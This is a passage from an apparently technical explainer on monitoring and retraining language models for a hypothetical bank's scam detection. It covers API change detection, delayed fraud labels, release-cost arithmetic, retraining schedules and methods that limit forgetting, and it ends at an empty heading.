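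*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports using GPT-4 on three dates to extract events such as deaths and hospital stays from the same heart-trial interviews. The model's agreement with expert reviewers was 87.5% in September 2023, 83.4% in January 2024 and 87.3% in April 2025. The first and last figures are almost equal, but the errors had changed. Specificity, the share of non-events the model correctly ruled out, went from 90.8% to 80.8% and then 97.5%, while the share of real events it caught fell from 96.1% to 91.7%. A bank that tracks only overall accuracy could miss a similar fall in the share of scams its model catches.

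*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found a selective change in a hosted model. Between June and August, one measured bias halved while a related one stayed the same. The supplier offered no dated name for the model, so the researchers could not have fixed the version more firmly. Models can be steady over shorter periods. *AI in respiratory care* asked six models the same 60 yes-or-no questions every day for a week and found no trend.

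Continuous monitoring gives a better idea of how often models change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted endpoints (a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They recorded log probabilities, which measure how likely each possible first word or word fragment of the model's reply was. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers replied to questions about the changes but declined to give details.

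Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the text. It looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the response, so that even a tiny change to the model can change which word is more likely. Over 23 days it found eight lasting changes at 53 endpoints. One provider's change log confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a different, larger one.

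These methods show that something changed but not whether the change matters to the bank, so after an alarm the bank should run the model on the full set of stored messages. It should use the same reasoning setting as in production, and repeat the run with reasoning off if staff ever switch it off to save money. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour seemed unaffected even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, it grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

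### Corrections and complaints

When staff dismiss a scam alert or rewrite a draft, the bank learns within hours that the system may be wrong. The bank should record a reason each time, such as "old figure", "harmless message" or "tone", because a fussier new manager can also raise the number of corrections. Corrections don't reveal every error. Fraud staff mainly see the messages that the model flagged, so they find its false alarms more often than the scams it missed. Staff may also miss outdated drafts because they trust the system and have stopped checking, or because they remember the old policy themselves.

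Complaints can reveal missed scams, but only once the customer notices the scam. A customer who reads that £85,000 is protected when the limit is £120,000 has little reason to complain. Complaints are also too few to show a useful trend, so the bank should follow up each one by searching for other customers who received the same wrong reply.

### Late and selective fraud labels

Confirmed fraud is the strongest evidence, but confirmation takes weeks or longer because the victim has to notice and report the scam, and then the bank has to investigate. The labels are also selective, because the bank investigates the messages its model flagged and the cases customers report, and tends to count everything else as harmless.

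Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages in a month involve scams. The model flags 200 messages, and investigators confirm that 60 are scams, so the true catch rate is 60%. A month later, 10 of the 40 victims whose scams the model missed have come forward. The bank now knows of 70 scams and calculates a catch rate of 86%. After a year, 30 have come forward, and the calculated rate for that same month falls to 67%. Recent months therefore look better than older ones even if nothing has changed.

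Measuring each month's catch rate at the same age, say 60 days after the month ended, removes much of this illusion, but it fails if the mix of scams changes. Buyers soon notice that a parcel hasn't come, while romance scams come to light much later. If romance scams replace purchase scams, fewer of the missed cases are discovered within the 60 days, and the measured catch rate can rise while the true rate falls.

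To find missed scams sooner, investigators have to check some messages that the model did not flag. In this example, only about one in 245 unflagged messages is a scam, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two. The bank can sample more heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold, then weight the results by counting a message with a one-in-ten chance of selection as ten. It should still sample some low-scoring messages, since a scam unlike anything in the training data may score very low.

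Katz suggests training a small "shadow" model on recent cases once enough labels have arrived, and comparing it with the live model. If the shadow model does clearly better, conditions have probably changed since the live model was trained. If both do badly, the problem may be in the data or the labels.

### Setting the alarm

The Bonferroni correction above covers 20 features but not repeated testing. A bank that runs the whole test every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. If the bank acts only when two independent daily batches in a row raise an alarm, it should expect about one a year, but it will notice a real shift at least a day later.

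Batch size involves a similar trade-off. With 100 messages in each batch, the corrected test needs a gap of about 0.26 to raise the alarm, so it would miss most new scams. In medicine, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) found in *AEGIS* that their alarm for differences between two hospitals became reliable only near batches of 500 patients. If the bank receives 100 messages a day, it needs five days to collect 500 messages. But with 10,000 messages in each batch, a gap of only 0.026 is enough, so the alarm will go off over differences that don't matter.

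The bank should therefore require a change to be large as well as statistically significant. For log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if the day-to-day difference in readings passed a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule suits a monitor that makes thousands of comparisons, but it would be far too strict for a bank looking for the first signs of a scam.

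How strict the alarm threshold should be depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only prompts an analyst to read 50 messages, the bank can tolerate several false alarms a month. If it starts retraining, the bank needs much stronger evidence, and Katz derives the threshold from the costs of retraining needlessly and of leaving a stale model in place. He also recommends requiring less evidence around product launches and policy changes, when shifts are more likely, and more in quiet periods. Before relying on any threshold, the bank can replay past data to check that the alarm would have gone off during known disruptions and only then.

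## What an update costs and how often to make one

An alarm is a reason to consider retraining, but a new version is worth releasing only if it saves the bank more than it costs. The bank therefore has to estimate its release cost, which is everything it spends or risks on one update, and how quickly its losses grow while it waits to update.

### The release cost

Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, proposed treating each update as an investment, which a firm should make only if it expects a sufficient return. They listed four costs: computing, predictions delayed during the update, labelling, and moving data. In their own experiment they counted only computing, reasoning that in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales, the right answer arrives a period later at almost no cost. At the bank, by contrast, someone has to investigate before anyone knows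 whether a message was part of a scam, and other staff then have to test and approve the new version.

The table shows what one new adapter for the scam detector might cost. The quantities are assumptions, which a real bank would replace with figures from its own records. The $150 hourly rate for engineers and reviewers comes from an example by Katz. The $60 hourly rate for fraud staff and other users is an assumption.

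| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | 3,000 messages, each read by two fraud staff for four minutes | $24,000 |
| Preparing data and comparing training runs | 80 engineer-hours | $12,000 |
| Compute for training | Five ten-hour runs on eight rented processors at $3 an hour each | $1,200 |
| Testing | 100 engineer-hours | $15,000 |
| Validation | 160 hours of independent review | $24,000 |
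| Documents and approval | 60 hours at the engineers' rate | $9,000 |
| Running old and new versions in parallel | $1,400 of compute and 40 hours of fraud staff | $3,800 |
| Teaching users what has changed | Half an hour for each of 200 staff | $6,000 |
| Expected loss from a bad release | 2% chance of losing $250,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | | **$100,000** |

Staff time makes up 92% of the total and compute less than 3%. If compute cost ten times as much, it would still be only about a fifth of the total. Katz's example of a retrain costs about $1,000, which covers four engineer-hours and an allowance for deployment risk. It has no separate entry for labelling or independent validation, which together account for almost half of the bank's cost.

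The expected loss from a bad release is the least certain item. The $250,000 could represent a faulty version that misses 25 extra scams, at $10,000 each, before anyone notices. If the chance of this were 20% instead of 2%, the item would rise from $5,000 to $50,000 and become the largest in the table. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of adopting language models, calculates such losses as the rate of wrong answers that escape detection multiplied by the average cost of each. For an update, the rate should include only errors the old version would not have made.

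Payments firms take even small losses of this kind seriously. In *How we built it*, a Stripe engineer explains that removing one component of the company's fraud model would have sped up training but reduced recall, the share of fraud caught, by 1.5%. The team considered this unacceptable and redesigned the rest of the model to make up the loss.

The release cost should include only what the bank would save by skipping a release. That excludes the one-off cost of setting up the training software and the cost of monitoring, which the bank pays however often it retrains. Labelling counts only if it is done specifically for the release. If fraud staff already label a steady sample of messages all year to measure the catch rate, the release cost falls to $76,000.

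### The interval with the lowest cost

Suppose 20 scam messages arrive each week, each one the model misses costs $10,000 on average, and the catch rate falls by one percentage point a week as the training data ages. Each week the model then misses 0.2 more scams than the week before, so the weekly cost of staleness grows by a = $2,000 each week.

A new version is already out of date when it goes live, because labelling, training, testing and approval all take time. The release lag, L, is the time between the date of the newest training data and the day the version goes live. If the bank releases a version every T weeks, the training data is L weeks old when a version goes live and L + T weeks old when the next one replaces it, so its average age in service is L + T/2. With a release cost of K,

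average weekly cost = K/T + a(L + T/2)

A longer interval spreads the release cost over more weeks but leaves the bank with an older model. To find the lowest point, set the derivative with respect to T, which is −K/T² + a/2, to zero. This gives

T = √(2K/a)

Stock managers use a formula of the same form to decide how much to order at a time.

| Case | Release cost | Release lag | Best interval | Average weekly cost |
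|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100,000 | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | $32,000 |
| Cheaper release | $25,000 | 6 weeks | 5 weeks | $22,000 |
| Shorter lag | $100,000 | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | $26,000 |

At the starting point, the bank pays $10,000 a week for releases, $12,000 because of the lag, and $10,000 because the model ages further between releases. The lag is the largest of the three costs, but it doesn't change the best interval because it affects every version equally. The bank could spend up to $69,000 more on each release to halve the lag and still pay no more than $32,000 a week overall, if it also lengthened the interval to 13 weeks.

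Even free computing would shorten the best interval between updates by only about a day. To get the release cost down to $25,000, the bank would have to cut staff time, for example by automating tests or labelling fewer but more informative messages.

The interval doesn't need to be exact. Releasing every 13 weeks instead of every ten would raise the average cost only from $32,000 to about $32,700 a week, so a quarterly schedule is fine. Releasing every five weeks or every 20 would cost $37,000 a week, and releasing once a year almost $66,000. Because the best interval depends on the square root of a, overestimating or underestimating a by a factor of four would change the interval only by a factor of two and cost the bank $5,000 a week more than the minimum.

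To measure a, the bank can keep its old versions and score every version on the same recent, confirmed cases. If a version trained three months earlier catches 12 percentage points fewer scams than the newest one, the catch rate is falling by roughly one point a week. Žliobaitė and colleagues similarly recommend running the previous model alongside its replacement until the next update and recording the gain from the update.

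An interval shorter than the lag can also cause skipped updates. With the cheaper release, the bank would start a new version every five weeks, although each takes six weeks to go live. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated a system that could work on only one retrain at a time. When the lag was 520 time steps and retrains were scheduled every 500, the system skipped every second one, so it completed only about ten of the 20 budgeted. If the same happened at the bank, it would start a version every ten weeks instead of every five, and the cost would rise from $22,000 to $24,500 a week. Planning a release every six weeks would cost about $22,200 a week.

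### When losses do not grow steadily

**Losses may level off.** A stale scam detector eventually misses nearly all new scams, but it still catches old ones, and other checks limit the damage. Suppose the cost of staleness stops growing after ten weeks, at $20,000 a week. A new version goes live with six-week-old data, so its staleness costs $12,000 a week, $8,000 less than the old version's. That saving shrinks to nothing over the next four weeks and totals $16,000, far less than the $100,000 the bank spent on the release. If losses level off only after 20 weeks, at $40,000 a week, one release can save up to $196,000, and the ten-week schedule is worthwhile again.

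The bank should therefore ask whether retraining pays at all before it asks how often to do it. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, derived a simple test. Over H periods, the best number of retrains is at most

H − √(α/d)

Here α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and d is the largest difference in error rate between consecutive models on any period's data. If the result is below one, the firm should not retrain. For example, ten periods with α = 0.9 and d = 0.01 give a result of about 0.5. The test is loose because it gives only an upper limit, and the firm has to estimate d from past versions.

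**Some changes come on known dates.** A policy change can make the model wrong overnight, so a gradual growth rate doesn't describe it well. If the bank has to retrain for a new policy, it should start at least one release lag before the policy takes effect, using old messages that staff have relabelled under the new policy. This isn't always possible. Banks had only thirteen days' notice of the final deposit limit, and the release lag in the example is six weeks. A bank that kept the limit in its model's weights would have sent wrong replies for weeks.

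**Fraud losses can jump.** Suppose a new scam adds $15,000 a week in losses, and the next scheduled release is eight weeks away. An emergency release could go live in four weeks, saving four weeks of losses, or $60,000. That is less than the emergency release's $100,000 cost, so the bank should add a description of the scam to the prompt and wait for the scheduled release. If the scam added $30,000 a week in losses, the emergency release would save $120,000 and be worth making.

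The calculation also depends on how long the scam will last. In *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025) studied when to spend a limited training budget if conditions change suddenly and then stay the same until the next change. They proved that training at full capacity right after a change and then stopping is the best fixed policy only if the expected remaining life of each set of conditions shrinks the longer it has lasted. Scams tied to the deadline for tax returns probably meet this condition.

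Other scams may follow the opposite pattern: most disappear within days, but those that survive a few months go on for years. Beytur and colleagues proved that intuitive ways of allocating the budget are not the best in this case. This gives the bank a reason to wait and see whether a scam lasts before releasing an update. Their model also assumes that data on the new conditions is available immediately, but fraud labels arrive late, so the bank would often have too few examples to train on right away.

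### What should trigger a release

The bank could release new versions on a fixed schedule, when a monitor raises an alarm, when a known event such as a policy change occurs, or when it expects the savings to exceed the cost. Known events are easy to handle once someone records them in the change log. It is harder to choose between a schedule, alarms and cost estimates for changes that nobody announces.

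Dasari compared retraining on a schedule with retraining when an alarm went off, in 3,933 simulated runs using an artificial task and data on network attacks and loan defaults. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrains. One alarm went off when recent errors passed a fixed threshold, and the other when ADWIN, a standard statistical test for drift, found that the error rate had changed. The table gives average accuracy on the artificial task after conditions changed, for models that stayed fixed between retrains.

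| Schedule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching between two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Calendar-based updates did best except when conditions kept switching, where the difference could have been due to chance. They also did best on average on the network and loan data. The error threshold mostly reacted to noise and used much of its budget before conditions changed, while ADWIN often failed to detect gradual change. Because fraud is rare, the error rate on the card-fraud data jumps around, and ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial set-ups.

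These results favour a calendar over simple alarms, with some reservations. Dasari used a simple linear classifier. The change always came halfway through the run, so an evenly spaced schedule was certain to have about half its retrains left. Labels arrived immediately, although Dasari expects late labels would hurt the alarms even more. The choice of schedule made no practical difference when the model learned from every new example as it arrived, but a bank that has to test and approve each version can't update its model that way.

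Neither of Dasari's alarms considered whether a retrain was worth its cost. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, developed a method that does, called CARA:

1. It measures the current model's errors on recent labelled cases, giving more weight to cases that resemble what users are now asking about.
2. It subtracts the errors the model made on its original data, weighted in the same way. What remains is the estimated cost of staleness.
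3. It expresses the cost of a retrain in the same units. An operator might decide, for instance, that five seconds of training is worth 150 wrong answers.
4. It replays past data to find the staleness threshold that would have given the lowest total cost, then retrains whenever staleness reaches that threshold.

The weighting prevents some unnecessary retraining. In Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's example, a property firm's customers ask only about mansions, so the firm gains little by retraining when the prices of studio flats change.

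On data about electricity prices, flight delays and forest types, CARA cost between 6% and 26% more than the best schedule that could have been chosen in hindsight, and ADWIN cost between 74% and 286% more. On the electricity data, CARA retrained about twice on average and ADWIN 20 times. However, the comparison measured cost using CARA's own estimate of staleness, which favours CARA. ADWIN's models were also more accurate, at 72% against 68% on electricity and 80% against 66% on forest types, so ADWIN may be the better choice where retraining is cheap. A version of CARA that retrained at a fixed interval, chosen from past data, came within 6% of the best schedule's cost on flight delays but cost 64% more on electricity.

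Regol and colleagues criticise CARA for assuming that the task stays equally difficult and that the data hardly changes. Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), counts actual errors and looks further ahead. It uses records of how a few past models performed over time to forecast the error rates of the current model and of models the firm has not yet trained, and the uncertainty of each forecast. It then adds up the future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, and takes the 95th percentile of each, the level that the cost should exceed only 5% of the time. It retrains if that level is lower for retraining.

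UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA had the lowest on the other. UPF's cost was 18% below that of the next best method on wildlife photographs, but only 0.1% below on a set of genuine and fake customer reviews, the task closest to fraud detection. The gain may also be small where releases are expensive, as they are at a bank. On the electricity data with a high retraining cost, UPF hardly ever retrained, and its total cost was only 3% lower than that of CARA, which never retrained. UPF did not need an exact estimate of the retraining cost. Regol and colleagues did not test it on language models.

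Katz reduces the decision to one inequality. A firm should retrain when

P(shift) > cost of retraining needlessly / cost of keeping a stale model

In Katz's example, an unnecessary retrain costs about $1,000 and a stale forecast costs $500 a day. If the firm would otherwise keep the stale model for ten days, it stands to lose $5,000, so it should retrain once it thinks a shift is more than 20% likely. The bank's emergency release in the example above would cost $100,000 to save $60,000, so it would not be worth making even if the bank were certain that fraud had changed. Katz recommends halving and doubling each cost to see whether the decision changes, which takes a few hours with a spreadsheet. He offers the rule as a way of reasoning and doesn't test it against other schedules.

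Katz wants evidence and costs, rather than a fixed schedule, to determine when to update, while Dasari's results support keeping the schedule. The two are compatible because Dasari tested alarms that ignored costs. A fixed schedule also lets a regulated firm book reviewers and committee meetings in advance. The bank could plan a release every quarter, or more often if its validation rules require it, and make an emergency release only when the expected savings exceed the full release cost. Dasari suggests combining a regular schedule with extra retrains in this way but did not test it.

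The bank should also be willing to skip a planned release. Before paying for labels and validation, it can check whether a small shadow model does much better than the live one. *COSMOS* (2025) describes a similar method for language models, which predicts the benefit of fine-tuning using a simple linear model and a small validation set. The bank would save little compute this way, but if a reliable forecast showed only a small gain, it could skip the update and avoid the testing and approval as well.

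### How often fraud and payments teams retrain

Public information about retraining schedules is patchy, and much of it concerns conventional fraud models, which score numerical features of a payment instead of reading text. In 2021 Stripe advertised that it could retrain its fraud models every day, including those customised for a single business. Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* reports that the company trained and evaluated new models daily. Stripe may not have put a new model into service every day, since it may have rejected many of them after evaluation.

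Training had become fast enough for this by about 2023. The redesign described in *How we built it* cut training time by more than 85%, to under two hours, so engineers could run several experiments in a working day. The fraud team also met weekly to discuss new tactics. Stripe gives no fixed interval for retraining its *custom fraud models*. In their documentation, it promises to retrain them as a business's products, customers and fraud patterns change.

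The interval formula helps to explain why a payments company might update so often. Daily releases are the cheapest option when each costs about 1% of a, or about $20 at the hypothetical bank, where a is $2,000. If a large payments network's weekly losses grew by $1 million each week, it could spend about $10,000 on each daily release. For scale, Stripe's *Shepherd* reports that one new fraud model blocked tens of millions of dollars more fraud a year than its predecessor. Much of that gain may have come from new features rather than fresher data, so it isn't a measure of staleness.

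Other teams publish their reasoning but not their schedules. Three of the researchers behind UPF worked on risk models at Cash App, a payments service. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* explains that customers and criminals change their behaviour, which is a reason to retrain, but that retraining takes compute, time and people. It doesn't say how often the company retrains.

The clearest figure for how often language models are updated comes from outside fraud detection. JPMorgan updates LLM Suite, its internal platform for staff, roughly every eight weeks, according to CeFPro Connect, which cites a CNBC interview with the bank's chief analytics officer. The platform uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the updates add more of the bank's data and connect more of its software. They are therefore more like changing retrieved documents and surrounding code than releasing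 a new adapter.

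## Retraining without losing what already worked

The bank has to teach the model to recognise new scams without making it worse at judging old ones. Training changes the weights to make the right answers to the current examples more likely. The same weights produce the model's answers to every other message, and ordinary training does nothing to protect those answers. Researchers call the resulting loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting.

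Retraining a model on one task can severely damage its performance on others. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles. On a test of ordinary conversation, the share of comparisons in which its answers beat GPT-4's fell from 41.6% to zero.

A bank's update is milder, because new scams resemble old ones, but it can go wrong in the same way. Suppose most of the new examples are investment scams that mention trading apps. The model may learn to treat any mention of a trading app as suspicious and start flagging customers who use a genuine one. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple classifier, that even correctly labelled examples can cause forgetting if training also fits their style.

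### Starting from the base model or the last version

The bank can train a new adapter on the original base model with all its old and new examples, or continue training the adapter already in service. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues compared these options in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), using Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 topics. They trained RoBERTa, an early language model, on 700 questions, then added 300 and trained it again on all 1,000. The table gives accuracy and negative flips on 4,000 test questions. The last three rows use methods explained below.

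| Method | Accuracy | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 82.8% | – |
| Retrained from the base model | 86.2% | 3.0% |
| Continued from the old version | 86.3% | 1.6% |
| Continued, training only a few added weights | 85.2% | 2.4% |
| Continued, with distillation | 85.8% | 1.5% |
| Continued, then interpolated | 85.5% | 0.8% |
| Average of four continued versions, then interpolated | 85.4% | 0.6% |

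Continuing training from the old version, rather than retraining from the base, nearly halved the negative flips without reducing accuracy. Schumann and colleagues found a likely reason on another dataset, where retraining from the base moved the weights three times as far from the old version as continued training did.

Training a new adapter from the base model prevents any faults in the current adapter from passing to later versions. The new adapter is also easier to document because it depends only on the examples the bank chooses today. The bank could continue from the last version for routine releases and start again from the base model when a policy has changed a lot, or when it can no longer explain how the current adapter came to behave as it does.

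### An adapter or the full weights

An adapter can cause severe forgetting even though it leaves the base model's weights unchanged, because it alters the model's output whenever it is switched on. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters, each less than 0.5% of the size of its Qwen base model, on 1,000 examples of tasks such as simplifying text or writing headlines. Average scores on six general tests fell by 15.4 points. The largest model, with 14 billion weights, fell from 68.3 to about 47, slightly below the score of a model a tenth of its size that had not been fine-tuned.

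Schumann and colleagues similarly found that training only a few added weights caused more negative flips and lower accuracy than continuing to train the full model.

The main advantage of adapters is that they let the bank keep its tasks separate. If it uses one adapter to flag scams and another to draft replies, retraining the first can't affect the second.

### How many old examples to mix in

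The simplest protection is replay, which means mixing old examples with the new ones. Riemer and colleagues didn't have the data used to train Qwen, so they replayed ordinary web text instead. They also tested a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the possible answers y, this is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

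It is zero if the two are identical. If the old model gives a 90% probability that a message is a scam and the new one gives 80%, the divergence of the new from the old is about 0.04. If the new one gives 60%, it is about 0.31. Riemer and colleagues minimised

loss on the new examples + β × KL(new model‖original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows average results across four sizes of model. The gain measures how much closer the model's answers came to the reference answers, on a scale where it had started at about 81.

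| Replayed texts per new example | β | Points lost on general tests | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | None | 1.5 |

Replaying one text per new example removed about two thirds of the loss. Replaying three or seven helped only a little more. Combining replay with a weak penalty preserved most of the general ability without hurting performance on the new task. A stronger penalty prevented forgetting but also limited learning.

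A bank has the examples that taught the model its current job, and these are better to replay than web text. One old example for each new one is a sensible minimum, but the bank can replay every old example that is still correct. These examples already have labels, and training compute was only $1,200 of the $100,000 release cost in the earlier example. If the model then learns too little from the new examples, the bank can give them more weight.

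*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests having the latest version of the model answer some old questions, then replaying the answers that score well instead of the original ones. This reduced forgetting more than ordinary replay did, although the paper describes ordinary replay as already a strong baseline.

### Examples that reflect a withdrawn policy

Some old examples have labels that are no longer correct. Suppose the bank used to treat payments to people the customer had never met as suspicious only if the customer mentioned being rushed, and now treats all such payments as suspicious. Its archive contains messages such as "I'm paying for my boyfriend's flight, we meet for the first time in March", labelled "not scam". Replaying them during retraining would teach the model the old policy again.

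If the bank continues training from the last version, deleting these examples isn't enough, because the current adapter has already learned from them and nothing in the remaining data would correct it. Staff should relabel them under the new policy and train on the corrected versions, which are especially useful because they show the model where the two policies differ. The bank should delete only the examples that staff can't relabel, perhaps because the new policy depends on a detail nobody recorded.

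If the bank records which policy version each label came from, it can look up the affected examples. Otherwise, it can search by topic, or use a model that takes a written policy as input to label each message under both versions, then send staff the messages whose labels differ. Past replies need the same check, since a reply that reassured a customer under the old policy may now be wrong. The bank should archive the original labels outside the training data in case it has to explain an earlier decision.

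### Methods that use the old model as a guide

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers developed several ways to reduce negative flips by keeping a new model close to the old one where the old one was right.

**Distillation** trains one model to match another's probabilities. Xie and colleagues minimised

loss on the task + α × KL(old model‖new model)

and applied the second term only to training examples that the old model got right and the new one was currently getting wrong. Across seven tasks, this reduced negative flips from 4.3% to 3.0% of cases when they retrained the same kind of model, and from 4.6% to 2.9% when they moved to a larger one. It didn't help everywhere. On one large task, flips rose from 3.6% to 4.3%.

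A majority vote among five new models did better when they were the same kind of model as the old one. It reduced flips to 1.9%, even though none of the five had learned from the old model. Voting averages out random differences between training runs, but the bank would have to run five models on every message.

**Weight interpolation** needs no extra training. Schumann and colleagues continued training from the old version, then took a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

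final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

On Banking77 this reduced negative flips to 0.8%, or about 32 of the 4,000 questions, compared with 120 for the model retrained from the base. The bank can try many values of α in an afternoon. If it uses LoRA, which stores each change as the product of two small matrices, it has to average the products, because averaging the matrices separately gives a different result.

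The average must not lean too far towards the old version. When Schumann and colleagues added new topics, accuracy on those topics fell rapidly to zero once the old weights dominated, because the old model had never seen them. Accuracy on a new type of scam would probably fall in the same way. Averaging also works poorly with a model retrained from the base, because averages of its weights and the old version's perform badly.

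**MUSCLE** deals with updates in which the base model changes too. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, first trained an ordinary adapter for the new base model, then trained it further into a "compatibility adapter" that learned from both versions. For each word or word fragment in a training answer, the loss is

m × KL(old model‖compatibility model) + (1 − m) × KL(new model‖compatibility model)

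where m is 1 if the compatibility model would currently get that word wrong, and 0 if it would get it right. On one multiple-choice test, this reduced negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. When the new model was already much better than the old one, there was little benefit. Flips between two generations of Microsoft's Phi models rose slightly on the same test.

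**FlipGuard** is designed for preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of answers marked to show which one people prefer. A bank might use this to improve draft replies. In the version for ready-made pairs, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, minimised

preference loss − γ × F × log p_new(preferred answer)

F is 1 if the new model gives the preferred answer a clearly lower probability than the old model did, and 0 otherwise, so the extra term applies only where training has made the model worse. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, FlipGuard reduced the share of answers that were worse than the old model's from 39.9% to 31.9% on general instructions, and from 53.6% to 28.0% on Chinese questions about safety and responsibility. Applying the extra term to every example gave 32.2% and 41.9%. FlipGuard also limited the damage to other skills. Preference tuning without it cut one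 model's score on school mathematics from 39.9% to 5.5%, compared with 24.7% when FlipGuard was used.

These methods behave differently after a policy change. Xie and colleagues' penalty stops applying to relabelled examples, because the old model's answer no longer counts as right. MUSCLE checks only whether the model in training is wrong, so on a relabelled example it can pull the model back towards the withdrawn policy. Echterhoff and colleagues tested a variant that follows the old model only where the old model is correct. This avoids the problem, but on one test the variant removed 20% of negative flips, compared with 34% for the standard method. Interpolation can't distinguish between examples, so it brings back some of the old policy along with the old model's other behaviour.

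### Learning from the model's own answers

Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to where the training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Researchers call training on the current model's own answers "on-policy".

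Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a Qwen model with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their general ability, while the supervised ones lost much of theirs. They suggest this is because a task usually has many good solutions. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already sometimes gives, so it tends to reach a solution close to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards a distant one.

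The researchers tested this explanation on a small network that had to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit was an acceptable label for an even image. This let them calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the network's existing answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting depended on how far training moved the network from its original answers, and reinforcement learning was one way to keep that change small.

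Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a Llama model on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its performance on other tests by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering performance on the other tests. They also found a cheaper alternative, in which the model answers the training questions and trains only on its correct answers, generating a new set before each pass through the data. Generating answers only once, before training began, did not prevent severe forgetting.

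This method suits scam detection because the bank can check answers automatically. For each message, the model writes a short assessment and a verdict, and the software keeps the assessments whose verdict matches the staff label. The method is harder to apply to draft replies because there is no simple test of whether a reply is good.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for such cases. One copy of the model is given the customer's question and a good example reply, while another is given only the question and writes its own reply. Training moves the second copy's word probabilities towards the first's. On science questions, the method beat supervised fine-tuning by four points for a model with 7 billion weights and by seven for one with 14 billion. It did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion, which was too weak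 to learn much from the example in its prompt. The method takes about 2.5 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. At the bank's prices, that would add about $1,800 to a release.

Self-distillation also protected a model that reasons before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on medical questions paired with only their final answers shortened the model's reasoning and reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%. A bank could damage a reasoning model in the same way by fine-tuning it on fraud cases that staff have labelled only "scam" or "not scam".

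Part of the apparent advantage of on-policy training may come from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared models learning from a teacher's answers with models learning from their own. At a low learning rate, performance outside the training task changed by at most 1.3 points with either method. At a high rate, it fell by 11 to 14 points. With one common form of the loss, models also learned the new task just as well at the low rate. But Chen and colleagues found that a low rate reduced forgetting but left supervised models worse at the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) notes that some earlier studies fixed the learning rate or chose it by new-task performance alone, which could exaggerate forgetting. The bank should try a lower learning rate before adopting a more complicated method,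 and judge each rate on old cases as well as new ones.

### Whether divergence predicts forgetting

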